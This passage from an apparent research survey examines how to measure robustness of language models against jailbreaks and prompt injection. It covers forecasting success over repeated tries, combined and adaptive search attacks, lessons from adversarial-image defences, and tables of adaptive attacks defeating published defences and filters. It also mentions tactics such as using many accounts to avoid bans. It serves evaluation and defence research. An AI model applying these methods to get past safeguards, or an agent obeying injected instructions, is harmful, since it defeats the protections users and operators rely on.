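This is slower than the formula for independent tries would suggest, since the chance that every try fails on any one request is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the difference using the original data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. Each request follows the exponential formula, but a few have such tiny chances of success that they dominate the average once the easier ones have broken. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Its curve fell faster than a power law, which fits the explanation because every request broke within the budget.

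Feng and colleagues turned this into a forecast. They fit a beta distribution to the success rates of individual requests and use its first parameter, α, which is small when many requests have very low chances. If a share *u* of requests survives *n* tries, the share that survives *N* tries is approximately

*u* × (*n* / *N*)^α

In the second row of the table, α is 0.5 and about 13% of requests survive 100 tries, so 13% × (100 / 1,000)^0.5 ≈ 4% should survive 1,000.

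The tests covered three attacks, two models and 159 harmful requests. Using results from 100 tries, the method forecast the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The obvious alternative, estimating each request's chance of success *p* from 100 tries and putting it into 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ for *N* tries, was off by 12 points. It underestimates the risk because it assigns zero chance of success to any request that failed in all 100 tries.

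The power law may be only an approximation. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) found that the exponent changes as the number of tries grows. In his model it slowly rises, so a forecast with a fixed exponent would tend to underestimate success at large budgets. His model, fitted on up to 100 variants of each request, gave good forecasts for 10,000 variants. It also treats new variants and repeated answers to the same variant as separate budgets. Most of his experiments added noise to the language model's internal representation of the text, which an attacker with only a chat window can't do. However, he found the same structure when he changed characters in the text instead.

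In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast failures too rare to show up in testing. They measure the chance that each test query produces the harmful behaviour, which may be far below 1%. They then take the ten queries with the highest chances and transform each chance *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory predicts that the highest scores will rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending this line estimates the highest chance in a much larger set of queries.

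The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true highest chance 72% of the time, with test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method based on the average query was too low in 72%. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but without the forecast, a developer whose test recorded no failures would have nothing to extrapolate from.

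Evaluators can use the same measurements to estimate the chance of at least one failure across all the queries. This chance can be high even when no single query is likely to cause one. For example, a million queries with a one-in-a-million chance each will produce at least one failure about 63% of the time.

All these methods assume that later attempts resemble earlier ones. Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who do not adapt, and they note that real attackers may adjust their queries to the model. Biroli likewise excludes attacks that revise a prompt in response to the model's answers. The forecasts are useful for estimating the effect of repetition, but a new forecast is needed once an attacker finds a new operator.

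### Combining operators

A grid of single operators also leaves out combinations. The 11 attacks in MLCommons' published results would make 110 ordered pairs and 990 ordered triples. Results for single operators poorly predict the results of combinations, because the second transformation can undo the first. For example, a paraphrase may remove an earlier change in spelling.

Bugnot, Choio and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Jailbreaking*, tried all 132 ordered pairs of 12 operators on 520 harmful requests and three older models. They counted a pair as successful only if both transformations survived in the final prompt and the pair did better than either operator alone. Only a small number of pairs succeeded, so adding them all to a grid could lower the grid's average attack success rate while making its best attack stronger. They applied the operators in a fixed order and ignored the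 models' answers, so they regard their results as a lower bound on what combinations can do.

The effect of combining attacks can be hard to separate from the effect of repeating them. On Llama 3.1 8B with SAGE, Zhang and colleagues found that an encoding attack succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single try, and that 100 tries with random character changes succeeded on 3% of requests. Combining the two, with the encoding used on all 100 tries, succeeded on 67%, which they describe as nine times the sum of the parts. But repetition alone could explain the increase, because if every request had a 4.7% chance of success on each try, 100 tries would succeed on 99% of them. The result is still bad for SAGE, although only 24% of requests got an answer with specific, usable help.

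### Searching with feedback

Repeating an operator that never works gains an attacker nothing, but feedback can help the attacker make progress before the first success. Suppose, as an idealised case, that a jailbreak needs ten particular words and there are ten options for each. A blind guess has a one in ten billion chance of being right. If the attacker can tell after each try whether the latest word was correct, 100 tries are enough. Real feedback is much noisier, but an attacker can still use a slightly less firm refusal as a sign of which change to keep.

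*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes most adaptive attacks as a loop. The attacker proposes some prompts, scores the model's responses, keeps the most promising prompts and uses them to propose better ones. A person, a search algorithm or another language model can run this loop. How much the attacker learns from each try depends on their access to the model. An attacker with the model's weights can calculate which changes to the input would help most. One who sees the probabilities of the next words can notice progress even while the model is still refusing, but one with only a chat window has to judge from the text of the answer.

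Attacks come in three grades. A *fixed prompt* is a static attack. A *generic search* runs a standard algorithm against the target and revises its prompts in response to the answers. A *tailored search* is designed around the defence. For example, if a filter checks the model's answers, the attacker redesigns the search to find harmful answers that the filter will pass. Some researchers, including Nasr and colleagues, call only a tailored search adaptive, but a generic search also changes in response to the model.

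In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) attacked Llama 2 Chat 7B, a model from 2023, with 50 harmful requests. Their fixed prompt never worked, so a grid that contained only that prompt would have recorded no successful attacks. Adding a random search, which used the model's word probabilities as feedback, raised the success rate to 50%. Starting the search from text that had already worked on easier requests raised it to 100%.

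But some of the gain from a search comes from repeated tries rather than feedback. An attack that revises its prompt 50 times and checks the answer each time has also had 50 tries. Beyer and colleagues separated the two effects by sampling the same number of answers from the prompt at each stage of five search attacks. Only one attack, which needs the model's weights, consistently found prompts much better than its first one. Another, in which a language model rewrites the prompt, improved less. For the other three, much of the apparent benefit of searching probably came from repetition. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and some of the attacks began with hand-written prompts that were already hard to improve.

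Searching also uses computation that the attacker could use to sample more answers. In the same experiments, one step of a search took as much computation as sampling between 35 and 392 answers. Moving some of the computation from search to sampling raised success rates by up to 37 points. A comparison between a search and a fixed prompt therefore needs to give both the same amount of computation, or it will exaggerate the value of feedback.

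A grid cell can hold a search procedure, as in HarmBench, and *p*(*g*, *a*) is then the chance that the whole procedure succeeds within a stated budget. The grid therefore includes part of the effect of feedback. A tailored search is harder to include because somebody has to redesign it for each defence. Two models in the same column would then face different attacks, which would make the grid less useful as a common test.

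### The defender moves first

A tailored search requires the attacker to know something about the defence. Security researchers usually assume the attacker does, following the principle Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883 that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Designs leak, and attackers can learn a lot by experimenting, so a defence that depends on secrecy may fail without warning.

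The order of moves matters for the same reason. A developer has to release a model with some particular set of defences, and the attacker can study them before choosing an attack. Imagine two defences and two attacks. Defence A stops only attack 1, and defence B stops only attack 2. If the attacker has to choose first, the developer picks the matching defence and the attack always fails. If the developer chooses first, the attack always succeeds. In general, for any set of defences *d* and attacks *a*, where *P*(*d*, *a*) is the attacker's chance of success,

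max over *a* of min over *d* of *P*(*d*, *a*) ≤ min over *d* of max over *a* of *P*(*d*, *a*)

The left side is the attacker's result when the attacker chooses first, and the right side is the result when the developer does.

A test with fixed attacks can rank a weaker defence above a stronger one, because developers can train against a benchmark's known attack operators before taking the test. The score then measures how well the developers prepared for those attacks and doesn't show how an attacker would adapt to the defence.

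Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works rather than how hard it is to break. They argue that a defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours is far less secure than a good cipher. This is a fair standard for a developer who claims that a model is robust. It is less helpful to a company choosing between two imperfect defences, one of which may be much harder to break.

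### Attackers who run out of tries

Most people who misuse a chatbot do not have a computing cluster, and the company that runs it can ban them. Testing against an almost unlimited attacker could therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is in practice.

Bans can make a large difference. Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p*, and each failed try has a chance *d* of getting the attacker's account banned. The chance of success before a ban is

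*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

With *d* at 10%, an attacker whose method works 20% of the time has a 71% chance of succeeding. The chance is 9% if the method works 1% of the time, and about 1% if it works 0.1% of the time. Bans therefore work well against an attacker who relies on thousands of unlikely tries, but poorly against one who already has a strong jailbreak.

Attackers can also get around the limit. Somebody with ten accounts and a method that works 1% of the time would succeed about 62% of the time, if the company didn't connect the accounts. More importantly, an attacker can practise elsewhere. Nasr and colleagues note that one well-known search attack uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to find a short piece of adversarial text. A company would probably notice this on its own service, but it can't see somebody running the search on a downloaded model. Andriushchenko and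 colleagues point out that jailbreaks developed for one model often work on another. One skilled person can also find a jailbreak and share it with people who couldn't have found it themselves.

Rando and colleagues consider the broader objection that layers of imperfect defences may reduce the chance of failure enough. They agree that such systems have clearly protected users, but they worry that complex and secretive systems are difficult for outsiders to test, and that rare successful attacks will matter more as models become more capable. Jones and colleagues raise a problem with optimised search, which can find failures so rare that they would never occur in practice. That is a good reason not to use search results to predict accidents among ordinary users, but it applies less to attackers, who can run a search too.

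In response to this objection, a tester should state a realistic budget and include the risk of detection in the threat model. But even an attacker with only ten tries will use them on the operator most likely to work, so a small budget doesn't justify going back to the mean. In the example with ten operators, the mean of 2% is the right figure only for an attacker who picks an operator at random, tries it once and gives up.

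## What did research on adversarial images learn about fixed sets of attacks?

Researchers working on image classifiers encountered the problem of fixed attacks several years before anyone was jailbreaking chatbots. An image classifier assigns a picture to a class, such as "truck" or "deer". An *adversarial example* is a picture altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour pictures of ten kinds of object. A common rule lets the attacker change each colour value in each pixel by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. An attacker who has the classifier's weights can calculate the *gradient*, which measures how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The standard attack takes a small step in the direction that increases the error fastest, brings the picture back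 within the limit if necessary, and repeats. *Robust accuracy* is the share of pictures that the classifier gets right whatever permitted change the attacker makes. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so researchers report the accuracy left after the attacks they have tried, which can overstate robust accuracy but never understate it.

### Ten detectors

By 2017, most attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, and several groups were trying to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of these detectors against three attackers. The first did not know a detector existed. The second knew everything about it, including its parameters. The third knew how the detector was trained but had no copy of the trained version.

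Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even against the attacker who did not know about them. Against the attacker with full knowledge, five added no robustness, three added a little and two helped only on simple datasets. One detector, which reads the classifier's internal layers, caught 99% of the adversarial examples from two simple attacks. When Carlini and Wagner switched to a stronger attack, still not aimed at the detector, the best version they could train caught 81% of the adversarial examples but wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary pictures. An attack aimed at the detector evaded it completely, though this required changes to the pictures that were 34% larger on average but still invisible.

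The original tests had failed because they used weak attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Some detectors had also learned a quirk of those attacks. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the pixels around the border are nearly always zero, and typical attacks changed them. One detector worked by detecting this difference, which an attacker can remove by leaving the border alone. The difference did not exist on CIFAR-10.

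Carlini and Wagner's first attempt sometimes failed too. One detector switches off random parts of the network and checks whether the answer stays the same. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from their first tailored attack. They then rewrote the attack to fool many randomised copies of the network at once, and it succeeded 98% of the time. A tester who had stopped after the first adaptive attack would have badly overrated the detector. Carlini and Wagner still rate it as the only one of the ten that they did not completely break, because they needed changes about five times larger to fool it on CIFAR-10.

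### Obfuscated gradients

A year later, when better attacks were in common use, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Seven relied on what they called *obfuscated gradients*. Such a defence deprives the attacker of a useful gradient but doesn't remove the adversarial examples it would have led to. Athalye and his colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

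Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in the value usually leaves the row unchanged, so an attack that relies on the gradient has none to follow. The designers adapted an attack to the encoding, and it reduced the classifier's accuracy to 50%. Athalye and colleagues ran the network normally but used a smooth approximation of the encoding to calculate the gradient, and accuracy fell to 0%.

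Other defences added randomness, so that the gradient from one random draw was misleading for the next, or used such long chains of computation that the gradient became vanishingly small or extremely large. One of the random defences resized and padded each picture by random amounts. The strongest attack its designers tried reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and they dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws and reduced accuracy to 0%.

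In most of these cases, the designers' attacks found few adversarial examples, and the designers wrongly concluded that few existed. Athalye and colleagues list some warning signs of this mistake. An attacker with the weights can do everything an attacker without them can, so attacks that ignore the gradient should not work better than attacks that use it. Yet on a network that combined thermometer encoding with another defence, adversarial examples made for a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, while the designers' direct attack lowered it only to 80%. Attacks should also always succeed when there is no limit on the size of the change, so if a classifier still gets some pictures right, the attack is probably broken.

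The other defence in that combination was *adversarial training*, in which developers keep finding new adversarial examples during training and teach the network to classify them correctly. It was one of the two defences in the study that did not obfuscate gradients. On its own, it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but with thermometer encoding added, accuracy under the new attack was 30%. The designers had trained the combined network against their own weak attack, which did not prepare it for a stronger one.

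### Thirteen defences with better tests

Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They found a stronger attack for each of thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences. The table gives six examples, all on CIFAR-10. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to about 8 steps in 255, or about a third of that for the diverse ensemble.

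| Defence | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the new attack | Main fault in the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping only the strongest signals in each layer, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Relied on attacks made for other networks and on short searches |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Unstable arithmetic hid the gradient |
| Diverse ensemble of networks | 48.4% | 0% | Several attacks stopped after ten steps |
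| Mixing each picture with others | About 57% | 43.9% | Averaged the results of failed attacks instead of averaging gradients |
| Dropping and rebuilding pixels, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | Did not average the gradient over the defence's randomness |
| A classifier with a detector for each class | 30% | 11% | Tried to fool every detector when fooling one was enough |

The designers of the diverse ensemble tested it against a long list of attacks, but three of the attacks were nearly the same, so when one failed the others were likely to fail too. Tramèr and colleagues first tripled the step size, which cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running the attack for 250 steps cut it to 10%, and three fresh starts per picture cut it to 7%. They then switched to a different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted picture and moves back towards the original. After a few repeats,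 accuracy was 0%. A grid benchmark can have the same weakness if many of its columns are variations on one operator.

Tramèr and colleagues used known tools, and most of their attacks were simpler than the ones the defences' designers had used. They conclude that nobody can fully automate an adaptive attack. They also offer an informal rule that, for any given attack, somebody can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust.

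The researchers picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, so the result does not imply that every published defence would fail. Some of the thirteen kept part of their robustness. For example, the detectors in the last row of the table could also work as a classifier on their own, and in that form accuracy fell only from 55% to 37%. All twelve design teams that replied confirmed the attacks on their defences.

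### ImageNet-C and unfamiliar corruptions

The closest image counterpart of a safety grid is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It crosses 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, with five levels of severity, and the usual score is an average over the 75 cells. The benchmark has no attacker, and Hendrycks and Dietterich say that they are not measuring worst-case changes.

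They also found that an adversarial defence which attackers had already bypassed gave substantial robustness to common perturbations. A model can therefore do well on average over a grid of this kind and still be easy to attack. The two kinds of robustness are related, though. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) found that networks trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10 also tended to do better on a corrupted version of the same pictures.

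Developers can improve an ImageNet-C score by training on altered pictures, a technique called data augmentation. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes it as still a dominant approach. The network may learn to cope with corruption in general, or only with corruptions like those it has seen. Mintun (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, developed a measure of similarity between the alterations used in training and the corruptions used in testing, and found that networks did better when the two were more similar. Mintun then chose new test corruptions that were unlike those in ImageNet-C, and recent augmentation methods did significantly worse on them. Some of the apparent progress on the benchmark therefore came from training that happened to resemble the test.

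ImageNet-C also leaves out some ordinary changes to images. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes that it includes three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur but no rotations, shifts or partly hidden objects. An average over the 75 cells therefore gives nearly half its weight to noise and blur and none to rotation.

Other researchers studied the same problem with an attacker. Most defences against adversarial examples assume a small limit on the change to each pixel or on the total change. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, created four new attacks that developers had not trained against, and found that existing defences gave little protection. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) gives a formal version of the problem. Let *N*(*x*) be the set of pictures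 that an attacker may substitute for picture *x*, whose correct class is *y*. The risk for classifier *f* is

*L*ₙ(*f*) = average over (*x*, *y*) of the maximum loss(*f*(*x*′), *y*), over all *x*′ in *N*(*x*)

The developer trains against a set *S* of pictures, but the real attacker has a larger set *T* that contains all of *S*. The risk under *T* is at least as high as under *S*. The difference depends on the pictures in *T* but not in *S*, and a test confined to *S* gives no information about those.

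### A fixed suite that worked

AutoAttack is strong evidence that standardised robustness tests can still be useful despite these failures. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed it as a set of four search attacks with fixed settings, so nobody has to tune it for each defence. Two of the attacks follow the gradient and adjust their step size automatically, each using a different measure of error. The third searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using the gradient.

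Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, most of them from recent papers at leading conferences. For 48 of the models, it found lower accuracy than the designers had reported. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the designers' figure, which they had obtained with an attack that needed far more computation. A slightly modified version also found lower accuracy than reported for all nine randomised models. Running an off-the-shelf test before publication would have caught most of the exaggerated claims.

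An earlier attempt at a standard test, DEEPSEC, had gone badly. It ran 16 attacks against 13 defended models, according to *AttackBench* (2024), so it was a grid of attacks and defences. In *A critique of the DeepSec Platform*, Carlini (2019) objected that DEEPSEC generated its adversarial examples on undefended models, so the attacks did not take the defences into account. He also objected that it averaged results over attacks instead of using the most effective one.

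Even taking the most effective attack can understate the danger, because different attacks work on different pictures. Suppose there are ten attacks and each fools the classifier on a different tenth of the pictures. The average and the highest success rate are both 10%, but an attacker who can choose an attack for each picture succeeds every time. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018) therefore recommends taking the best attack on each picture before averaging over pictures, and AutoAttack does this. The difference is clear in one of Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 models:

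| Way of scoring the same model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Designers' claim | 58.6% |
| Average over the four attacks | 47.0% |
| Most effective single attack | 31.2% |
| Most effective attack for each picture | 29.4% |

Used alone, two of the four attacks would have supported the designers' claim. On another model, accuracy was 89.5% under one gradient attack and 0% under the other. The suite works partly because its attacks tend to fail for different reasons.

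Croce and Hein's AutoAttack is a fixed set of generic search procedures, each of which looks for a new change to each picture on each model. A saved set of adversarial pictures would be much weaker. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best attacks carried over from another network typically succeed less than half the time.

The search also had favourable conditions. Researchers had agreed on which changes to allow and had set the limit low enough that the correct class should stay the same, so any change of answer within the limit was an error that a computer could detect without a judge. The attacker had the model's weights, and the gradient usually pointed towards a successful change. Croce and colleagues built RobustBench, a public leaderboard, around these conditions. They excluded three kinds of defence that interfere with the search: those with gradients of zero, those that behave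 randomly and those that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify a picture. They acknowledged that this may bias the leaderboard, but preferred reliable results on some defences to unreliable results on all.

Within those limits, the estimates look fairly good. The top CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard at the time kept 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack and 66.56% under the strongest known evaluation. The model's own designers reported the second figure, so it doesn't come from an independent attempt to break the defence. An older adversarially trained model provides better evidence, because many researchers had attacked it and the two best attacks differed by only 0.03 points. When many people try to lower an accuracy figure and their best results nearly agree, the figure is probably close to the true one. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as still the most widely used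 standard benchmark for adversarial robustness.

For the defence in the first row of the table of thirteen, AutoAttack exposed most of the exaggeration in the reported accuracy but did not find the true level. The designers had reported 52.4% accuracy for one version, and AutoAttack measured 18.5%. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack was doing better than the gradient attacks, which was one of the warning signs from 2018. They gave it 30 starting points instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack for this defence and reduced the accuracy of a version of it to 0.16%.

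Croce and colleagues then added an automatic warning that appears when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. They also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, partly because developers might otherwise design defences to suit AutoAttack. The leaderboard lists the AutoAttack result beside the lowest accuracy anyone has found, so a successful adaptive attack corrects a defence's entry without changing the common test.

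### What language models lack

Language models meet few of these conditions. There is no agreed limit on how an attacker may change a request, since any text might be a jailbreak. Success is also harder to recognise. A classifier that calls a truck a deer is wrong, but scoring a chatbot's answer requires a judgement that may itself be mistaken.

Gradients are also less useful for attacks on text than on images. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but no word is only slightly different from "explosive", so an attacker who calculates a helpful direction still has to jump to an actual word. Nasr and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, point out that small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects on a model's behaviour.

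Many language-model products would also break RobustBench's entry rules. They often choose words partly at random, and many have safety filters, which detect and reject adversarial inputs. Tramèr and colleagues note that testers can't apply AutoAttack directly to defences of this kind.

The largest difference is in the quality of the automated attacks. On images, algorithms that need little computation find adversarial examples far more effectively than any person could, and people adapt the algorithm to the defence. Nasr and colleagues report that automated attacks on language models are slow, computationally demanding and hard to tune, and that expert humans routinely do better by trial and error. An ordinary image classifier is therefore probably robust to changes within the stated limit if AutoAttack fails to fool it and none of the warning signs appear, whereas a skilled person may still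 be able to jailbreak a language model in an afternoon after an automated search has failed.

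## How much do results change when attackers of language models adapt?

In published tests, letting the attacker adapt has raised attack success rates on language models by anywhere from a few percentage points to more than 95. Nasr and colleagues (USENIX Security, 2026) found the largest rises. They attacked 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero.

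### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Most of the 12 defences are meant to stop prompt injection, often in *agents*, language models that can use tools such as email or a calendar. Nasr and colleagues tested eight of them in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an email might contain hidden instructions for the agent to write to a stranger. They used other benchmarks for the remaining four, including HarmBench for the two that target jailbreaks.

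The team used four kinds of attack, each with different access:

- The *gradient* attack needs the model's weights, and the team used it against only one defence.
- In the *reinforcement learning* attack, an attacking model makes five attempts in a row and sees the answer and a score after each. Training then makes the attempts that scored well more likely. The scores depend partly on the probabilities that the target gives to particular words.
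- The *evolutionary* attack keeps a pool of promising texts, which a language model rewrites, for up to 800 queries per scenario. It needs only the target's answers and actions, although against filters it also received the filter's confidence score.
- The *human* attackers were more than 500 people in an online contest.

### Results by type of defence

Three of the defences are prompts. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues report that AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, while the evolutionary attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The third, RPO, is a safety prompt that software has optimised on known jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning succeeded against it 98% of the time, and the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time.

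In the full AgentDojo results, the 1% figure appears only where Spotlighting protects MetaSecAlign 70B, whose developers had already trained it to resist prompt injection. Without Spotlighting, the fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time on that model. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same attack succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so even a static test showed that Spotlighting did very little there.

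Training a model on known attacks did no better. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the evolutionary attack succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded every time against StruQ, which is also meant to stop prompt injection, and Circuit Breakers, which is meant to stop jailbreaks.

Four of the defences are safety filters. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the evolutionary attack succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of them. It succeeded 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard, but PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

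The last two defences rely on something the attacker doesn't know. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the suspect text. An attack using reinforcement learning produced texts that passed this check and still redirected the model to the attacker's task, with over 80% accuracy. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and looks for actions that occur both times, since these probably came from the hidden text. The evolutionary attack reached a 95% success rate against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B.

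The table gives the AgentDojo results for two commercial models.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, evolutionary attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, evolutionary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
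| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so its results can't be used to choose between defences for that model. The evolutionary attack succeeded on 47% to 81% of scenarios.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness. Their results for GPT-5 Mini don't quite support this, because Spotlighting lowered the evolutionary attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. With 80 scenarios in each condition, the standard error on that difference is about 7 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The researchers expect a larger attack budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, and they may well be right, but they didn't test it.

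The static figures in the table come from a single attack template. A grid with a dozen attack operators would probably have found more failures, so the table overstates how much a tester would gain by replacing a good grid with an adaptive search.

### The human contest

The contest offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges built from AgentDojo tasks. Contestants typed the hidden text into a box and watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked. The organisers disguised the models' names and didn't say which challenges had a defence. Contestants beat all 40 challenges and produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 69 on MELON.

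The contest and the automated evolutionary attack shared 29 scenarios. Contestants as a group succeeded on all 29, while the evolutionary attack succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because up to 500 people tried each scenario and the evolutionary attack ran only once. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the evolutionary attack, which did better than the other two. Much of the human advantage therefore came from having many people try different ideas.

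The contest's success rates per submission are harder to use. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 44% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 29% without it, but the difference doesn't mean that Spotlighting helped the attackers. Shorter attacks earned more points, so contestants had a reason to keep submitting after they had succeeded, and different people may have entered the two challenges.

The claim that contestants beat everything also depends on the definition of success. The contest required the agent to complete both the user's task and the attacker's, but the main results count the attacker's task alone. In the contest's tables, the success rate against GPT-5 in one pair of challenges rounds to 0.0%, with or without a filter. The looser definition may explain why the claim doesn't match that figure.

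### Tests by other groups

Several other groups have compared static and adaptive attacks, usually with smaller budgets or smaller models. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on agents built from two small open-weight models. The attackers had the weights of both the agent and the defence, and each attack took about half an hour on one processor. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence that had held static attacks to low rates, such as 12% for one agent with extra training.

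The rises were smaller on 16 longer AgentDojo tasks. Attacks succeeded on nine tasks with no defence, seven with a warning in the prompt and five with a language model checking for injections. Zhan and colleagues suggest that longer documents make the search harder. With so few tasks, the two defences may have helped a little or not at all.

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six adaptive attacks against seven existing defences. Three of the defences had looked strong against fixed attacks on Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model. The best of five fixed attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time against PIGuard, 6.0% against MELON and 4.5% against MetaSecAlign. The best adaptive attack succeeded 50%, 30% and 25% of the time against the same three. Averaged over all seven defences, the best attack's success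 rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones.

Some of that rise may come from the choice of test cases. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but had the resources to run the adaptive ones on only 40, which they chose because the undefended model already failed on them. With PIGuard, the fixed attacks succeeded in 24 of 420 cases (5.7%) and the adaptive attacks in 20 of 40 (50%). In the extreme case, 20 of those 24 cases could have been among the 40 chosen, and adaptation would have added nothing. That is unlikely, but ruling it out would take results for the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases.

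At least one of six simple fixed attacks had worked on each of the 40 cases when the model had no defence, but the best adaptive attack succeeded on only 57.5% of them. An adaptive search with a modest budget can therefore miss failures that trying a list of old attacks would reveal.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) used three commercial models as both attackers and defenders in 21 scenarios. The attacker had up to 15 attempts and remembered them all, while the defender kept no memory between attempts. First attempts succeeded 0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and 1% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within 15 attempts, the success rates reached 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, respectively, and were still rising when the attempts ran out.

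These first attempts are a poor substitute for a grid score, because each was a single improvised attack, while a grid contains attacks that have already worked somewhere. Jain and colleagues had also revised the scenarios so that attacks could succeed over several rounds, which makes a low initial success rate and a later rise more likely.

Jailbreak defences can fail in the same way. JBShield raises an alarm only if it finds signs of both a harmful request and a jailbreak inside the model. Its designers reported that one attack succeeded 0% of the time, even after they modified it to evade the detector. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) redesigned the attack to hide only the sign of a harmful request, and it succeeded 53.4% of the time in their strongest setting.

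The table compares the main results. "Static" includes first attempts for Jain and colleagues and the designers' own modified attack for JBShield.

| Study | Target | Static | Adaptive | Attack budget | Attacker's access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign 70B | 1% | 99% | 800 queries per scenario | Answers and actions |
| Nasr and colleagues | PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 800 queries per scenario | Answers, actions and filter scores |
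| Zhan and colleagues | Extra training on Vicuna 7B | 12% | Over 50% | 500 search steps per case | Weights |
| He and colleagues | PIGuard on Qwen3 4B | 5.7% | 50% | 200 runs of the agent per case | Answers, actions and outcomes |
| He and colleagues | MetaSecAlign on Qwen3 4B | 4.5% | 25% | 200 runs of the agent per case | Answers, actions and outcomes |
| Jain and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% | 15 attempts | Answers and outcomes |
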